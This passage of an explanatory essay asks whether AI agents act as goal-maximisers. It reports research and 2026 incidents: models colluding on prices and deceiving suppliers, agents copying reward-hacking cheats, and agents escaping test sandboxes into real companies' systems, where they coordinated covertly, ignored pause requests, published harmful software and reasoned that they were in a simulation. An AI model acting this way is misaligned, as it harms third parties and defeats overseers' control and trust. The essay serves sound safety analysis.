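Suppose that customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three models keep the agreement, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If Sol undercuts the others by a cent, it sells all 90 and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. But if the others cut their prices to cost the next day, Sol earns nothing more, whereas it would have earned $58.50 over three days if all three had kept the agreement. An agent that wanted the highest balance after a year should therefore cheat only if it expected its rivals to respond slowly or to cheat first, so Sol's move, though ruthless, may not have maximised its balance.

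Agents can also keep prices high without any agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. Nobody told the models to collude and they couldn't communicate, yet they soon charged more than competition would normally allow, partly to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the prices a lot. One would expect patient profit-seekers to keep prices high, although a fixed rule such as "don't start price wars" would have much the same effect.

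Language models don't always maximise their winnings in bargaining experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept £1 out of £10, but people often refuse such offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reviews several studies in which language models also rejected low offers, unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximisers.

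Refusing an unfair offer is compatible with maximising expected utility. If unfairness bothers a player as much as losing £3 would, accepting £1 is worth −£2 to her and refusing is worth £0. The refusals are evidence against the assumption that an agent's utility is just the money it receives. Albayaydh and Zhao also cite a study that is harder to reconcile with maximising expected utility, in which models often accepted offers that were worse for them than an available alternative. They suggest that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too soon.

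Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy in such an auction doesn't depend on what the others do. If a lamp is worth £10 to her and she bids £10 against a rival's £8, she wins and pays £8. Bidding £9 wouldn't have lowered the price, and if the rival had bid £9.50, it would have lost her the lamp and a 50p profit. So she should bid exactly what the lamp is worth to her. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though it usually came close, and the bidder who valued the lot most still won every time. Whether auction designers can rely on bidders being rational can therefore depend on which model is bidding.

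Models that trade in financial markets come closer to the textbook's rational agent. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a study in which markets of language models kept prices near their fundamental value, with smaller bubbles than markets of people, but also one in which the models were about as limited in their rationality as humans. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, place models that shop for somebody else between human bias and economic rationality. They note that small nudges sway models more than people, which could be expensive for a customer whose agent meets a skilful seller.

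### The job and the worker

These experiments combine a role assigned in the prompt with a disposition the model acquired in training. Maresca told half of his traders to have a high tolerance for risk and the other half a medium one, so their caution came from the role. Much of the greed in the ultimatum game also came from the role, since it appeared when the models were prompted to be greedy.

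The instruction to make money explains why the models in the vending tests pursued profit, but not what they did beyond that instruction or against it. Claudius gave discounts although its instructions asked for profit, so its eagerness to please was a disposition. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had the same task, but only one of them routinely deceived its suppliers, so the difference probably came from their training. One could test whether a model is disposed to accumulate money by asking it to run a canteen that only breaks even. If it still hoarded cash and fixed prices, the prompt could not be the reason.

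This distinction matters for the claim that markets will make the economic model true. A company that wants a profit-maximiser may be able to get a rough one by instructing a model to maximise profit, without anyone training the model to value profit. The maximiser would then be the model and its instructions together, and its owner could stop the maximising by rewriting a sentence of those instructions. Omohundro's machine would resist such a change. Hendrycks's argument gives a reason to worry that agents could come to resist it too, since those that are hard to change or remove would last longer. None of the vending results tests this.

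### Stories that could make themselves true

Models could also become ruthless maximisers because their training text describes AI that way. That text includes decades of fiction and research about machines that deceive people and seize power. If a model learns from it how an AI behaves, and then learns that it is an AI, it may behave the same way. The persona account would predict this effect, and Alexander Turner warned in 2025 that such "self-fulfilling misalignment" might already be affecting models.

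Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They wrote one set of documents stating that Claude often games its tests and another stating that it rarely does. Neither set contained examples of how to game tests. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and sometimes tried to overwrite the code that checked their work. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious behaviour, but a slight difference remained in some tests.

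In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues studied the first stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text described AIs that behaved badly or well. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one harmful but tempting. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs raised this, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. Training the models as assistants reduced these effects but didn't remove them.

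The 45% is weak evidence that ordinary text makes models malicious, because random guessing would pick the harmful option half the time. The fall to 9% is much better evidence that descriptions of AI can influence how a model behaves. However, the models were small and answered questions about imaginary situations, and Tice and colleagues added far more text about AI than training data would normally contain. The result also gives developers a remedy, since they can add better stories about AI as well as remove bad ones.

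Imitation would not necessarily produce an expected-utility maximiser. A model that copied a scheming computer from a film might seize control of a building because the computer in the film did, even if this served none of the model's own goals. An agent shaped by competition should cheat where cheating has been rewarded, even in mundane settings, whereas one that imitates stories should misbehave most when its situation resembles a story. Researchers could distinguish selection from imitation by giving an agent that runs a shop the same chance to profit from a lie in an ordinary invoice dispute and on the night before its owner plans to shut it down.

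## 2026: whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal

A maximiser with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time. If Bostrom's paperclip machine did one job 30 times, it would try to make more paperclips in all 30 runs, while a system with no stable goal might fail differently in each. A study published in January 2026 measured whether AI errors are consistent in this way or vary between runs. That summer, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, so both sides of the argument had more serious failures to explain.

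### Error, bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are scattered but right on average.

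Suppose three models have to set a greenhouse to 20 degrees. The first always sets it to 23, so its error is 3² = 9, all of it bias. The second chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average is correct and its error is again 9, but all of it is variance. The third chooses 21 or 25 equally often. Its average is 23, so its bias² is 9, and each answer is 2 degrees from that average, so its variance is 4. Its error is 9 + 4 = 13 and its error-incoherence is 4/13 ≈ 0.31.

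Decision theorists mean something different by incoherence. Maurice, the traveller with circular preferences, is incoherent in their sense, but he might make the same choices every time and so score 0 on this measure.

The study grew out of a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, published in 2023. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by how coherently they behave. The entities that the first group thought more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether measurements of AI systems would agree with these impressions.

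### Longer reasoning, larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, in most cases with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. On every task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run, whereas one would expect more consistent responses from an agent with a firm drive to survive.

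Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty might explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones were more incoherent but about as accurate. Even so, length may not be the cause, because a long argument can make more wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

A larger reasoning budget made most models slightly less incoherent, and averaging several attempts helped more. If the third greenhouse model averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.31 to 0.1. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file, even if the agent left the file alone in three other runs.

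Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

In an experiment that bears directly on the maximiser model, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, which works like a walker who steps downhill until she reaches the bottom of a valley. The networks learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, then had to complete whole walks using their own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

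"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Its example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What the measure leaves out

A critic argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with the danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, but it scores close to 1 because nearly all of its error is variance. The critic saw no reason to rule out such a model pursuing goals against our interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0.

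The critic also thought the abstract was misleading about the effect of model size. In most experiments, larger models were about as coherent as smaller ones, or more coherent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. The critic added that the smallest networks in the walking experiment missed the bottom of the valley because they weren't capable enough to reach it, so we can't infer anything about wrong goals from their bias.

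Hägele and colleagues also argued from theory that a language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and that only a vanishingly small share of all possible systems of this kind optimise a fixed quantity. The critic replied, in text written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Companies do not pick systems at random, and they are spending heavily to train ones that can solve hard problems over long periods.

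One of the researchers agreed with part of this and wrote that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

These criticisms weaken the forecast more than the finding about long reasoning. Every task had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the training objectives behind them was badly misspecified. They expect bias to dominate where a company has trained a model on the wrong objective, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. The experiments also date from the summer of 2025, so they did not include the agents of 2026. In the tests that went wrong in 2026, Claude models kept working at one exercise for roughly 10 to 34 hours. This suggests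 that the best agents are less likely to fail by being distracted by poetry, but it doesn't contradict the measurements, which compare separate runs.

### Models that overshot their targets

Some failures on long tasks have a definite direction. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in charge of simple simulations that run for many steps. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. According to a summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, the models often ignored such targets and began increasing the quantity without limit. The breakdowns began at different times in different runs, but the actions that followed were usually similar. The researchers argue that the models did more than lose track of the conversation, because their failures consistently resembled the behaviour of a runaway maximiser.

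A model that does this is not maximising the utility function it was given. Suppose it has to keep 10 litres of water in a tank, and its utility is −(x − 10)², where *x* is the number of litres. At 10 litres it scores 0, the highest possible score, so an expected-utility maximiser would stop adding water. If the model adds another litre on each of the next ten turns, it ends with 20 litres and a score of −100.

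The model may have acquired the goal of getting as much water as possible, or it may just be repeating its last action, since language models readily continue patterns in the text before them. We could find out by giving it a second, faster tap that adds five litres a turn. A model with that goal would switch to the new tap, while one repeating itself would keep using the old one.

### Cheating copied from teammates

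An agent's apparent goal can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which had to write programs that would pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated in this way, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

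An expected-utility maximiser could behave like this. Suppose an agent values passing at 1 and breaking the rule at −0.3. It will cheat only if it thinks cheating has more than a 30% chance of passing. A teammate's success might raise its estimate from 10% to 90%, and it would then cheat even though its utility function had not changed.

Permission doesn't fully explain the cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's code shows agents how to cheat as well as giving them permission. Permission evidently still matters, because 30 of 68 agents working alone, with no example to copy, cheated after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests is accepted.

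The effect was mostly confined to the conversation in which it arose. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The network's parameters were the same throughout, so fitting a utility function to this model would give different results depending on what it had just read.

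Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which Vaid had planted one cheat. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain the difference between models, but tested only one Anthropic model.

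### The tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It found a fourth incident in August. In each case Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

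Anthropic at first mainly blamed this mistake. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were part of the simulation. People at OpenAI also made mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he didn't know the details of OpenAI's set-up.

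Human error explains how the models reached real companies, but not what they did there. It also doesn't explain the access in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

The errors that matter may have come earlier, when the companies designed and trained the models. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. We take the intentional stance when we predict what a system will do from what it is trying to do, and the design stance when we predict it from what its makers designed it to do. Salvaggio finds both useful, but objects that AI companies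 now rely on the intentional stance alone, which shifts the blame from the makers to the machine.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 supports Salvaggio's point. Anthropic trained two versions, one partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, so the company released that one. It now considers that choice a mistake. But tracing a model's behaviour to design decisions doesn't rule out that the model has a goal, since designers can also produce a maximiser by accident.

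### Single-minded pursuit of a task

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander accepts that OpenAI's models were in some sense only doing what they were told, but thinks this is what we should expect misalignment to look like. The paperclip machine, too, is dangerous only because its task is its sole goal.

Anthropic moved towards this view in September, when it withdrew its first explanation. It found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned exercise, but it did find recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a task. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Researchers restarted the model from points midway through this run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only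 when the evidence was unambiguous.

We can work out what values would make a maximiser act like this. Let finding the text add 1 to its utility, let harming a real company subtract *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the company is real. Attacking then has an expected utility of 1 − p · c. If *c* is 50, the agent should stop as soon as *p* exceeds 2%. An agent that still attacks when *p* is 70%, but stops when it is certain, must have a *c* between 1 and about 1.4, which means it considers harming a real company only slightly worse than failing an exercise. A simple rule, such as "stop only when you are sure", would produce the same behaviour without weighing the harm against the benefit.

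The OpenAI case looks even more like the pursuit of a goal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. They found a way to exchange messages that the company had not intended, and shared out the work. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used these messages to help each other cheat and 700 joined the attack. Most already had the answer to their task but believed the grader would also check how they had got it. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group, much as instrumental convergence would predict.

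The grader did not in fact check the method, so days of effort added nothing to the agents' scores. This is not evidence against their being maximisers, because a maximiser can work hard on a false belief. Better evidence is that the agents ignored one another's requests to pause and adopted goals from one another's messages, whereas the machine Omohundro described would have protected its own goals.

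### Habits and unfinished stories

Anthropic identified a second fault, which it calls biased reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly found reasons to believe that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In expected utility theory, an agent's beliefs do not depend on what it would like to be true. If Mythos 5 believed what it wrote, it departed from the theory, because its task influenced its estimate of the facts. If it was making excuses instead, there is a stronger case that it was single-mindedly pursuing a goal. Anthropic's studies of the network's internal activity weakly favour the second possibility.

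Training could have produced such a habit. Many of Claude's training exercises are simulations, so a model that is unsure may tend to assume it is in another one. Anthropic found milder examples of biased reasoning in the training records. If the exercises had consistently rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more frequent during training, but it didn't. The company could not identify a single cause.

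OpenAI has clearer evidence that it reinforced bad behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the test. As with the learned reward-seeking in earlier experiments, however, we can't tell from the reinforcement alone whether the model acquired a habit of probing or a goal that probing served.

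Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue instead, in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, that language models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun and cannot notice when it stops making sense. A person who kept running into obstacles would ask whether the plan was still a good one. This account fits Mythos 5 well, because the model took the automatic scanners that installed its software to be scripted characters in the exercise. It fits less well with an Anthropic research model that decided its target was real and stopped. But stopping may have been luck, since the same model usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it.

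Archer and Suhendra also think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because the AI would have fully general intelligence but be unable to see that an order is absurd. Their argument has the same gap as Chiang's appeal to insight, since a machine might see the objection to its plan and carry on anyway. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to its goal of finding a solution.

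The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that these purposes come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He holds that current AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals their makers did not intend. This distinction may matter for how we should treat AI systems, but it matters little to a company whose computers an AI system has entered, because a system can pursue a goal that came from outside just as persistently as one of its own.

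### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, since a badly designed test can let out a model that has bad habits and also keeps trying to finish its task. But they predict different results when researchers change one factor at a time.

Researchers could test whether agents are pursuing a goal by changing which actions serve it. If they restarted OpenAI's agents and convinced them that the grader checked only the answer, agents pursuing a high score should submit the answer they had and stop, while agents acting out of habit might carry on attacking. A goal-directed agent should also switch to an easier legitimate route if one became available.

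Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face case and ran models with different training in it. None of the eight ordinary models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to game its tests did so in 38% of runs. This shows that rewarding a model for cheating during training can make such an attack more likely. To learn whether the training gave the model a goal or a habit, researchers would have to vary that model's incentives as well.

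Finally, one can keep the set-up the same and change the model. In a simulated version of the test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, it did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models faced the same flaws in the set-up, so those flaws cannot explain the difference.

We can apply Hägele and colleagues' measure to these figures if we count a harmful run as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and treat the scenario as a single task with a target of 0.

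| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Mythos 5's failures were mostly systematic, and the safer of the two models was the more "incoherent", as the critic's example would suggest. But a systematic failure can come from a firm habit rather than a goal. The rates are also uncertain, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

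Studying the original incidents would give better evidence, but only the companies have the models and the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. METR wants outside researchers to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse how the companies trained them. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.
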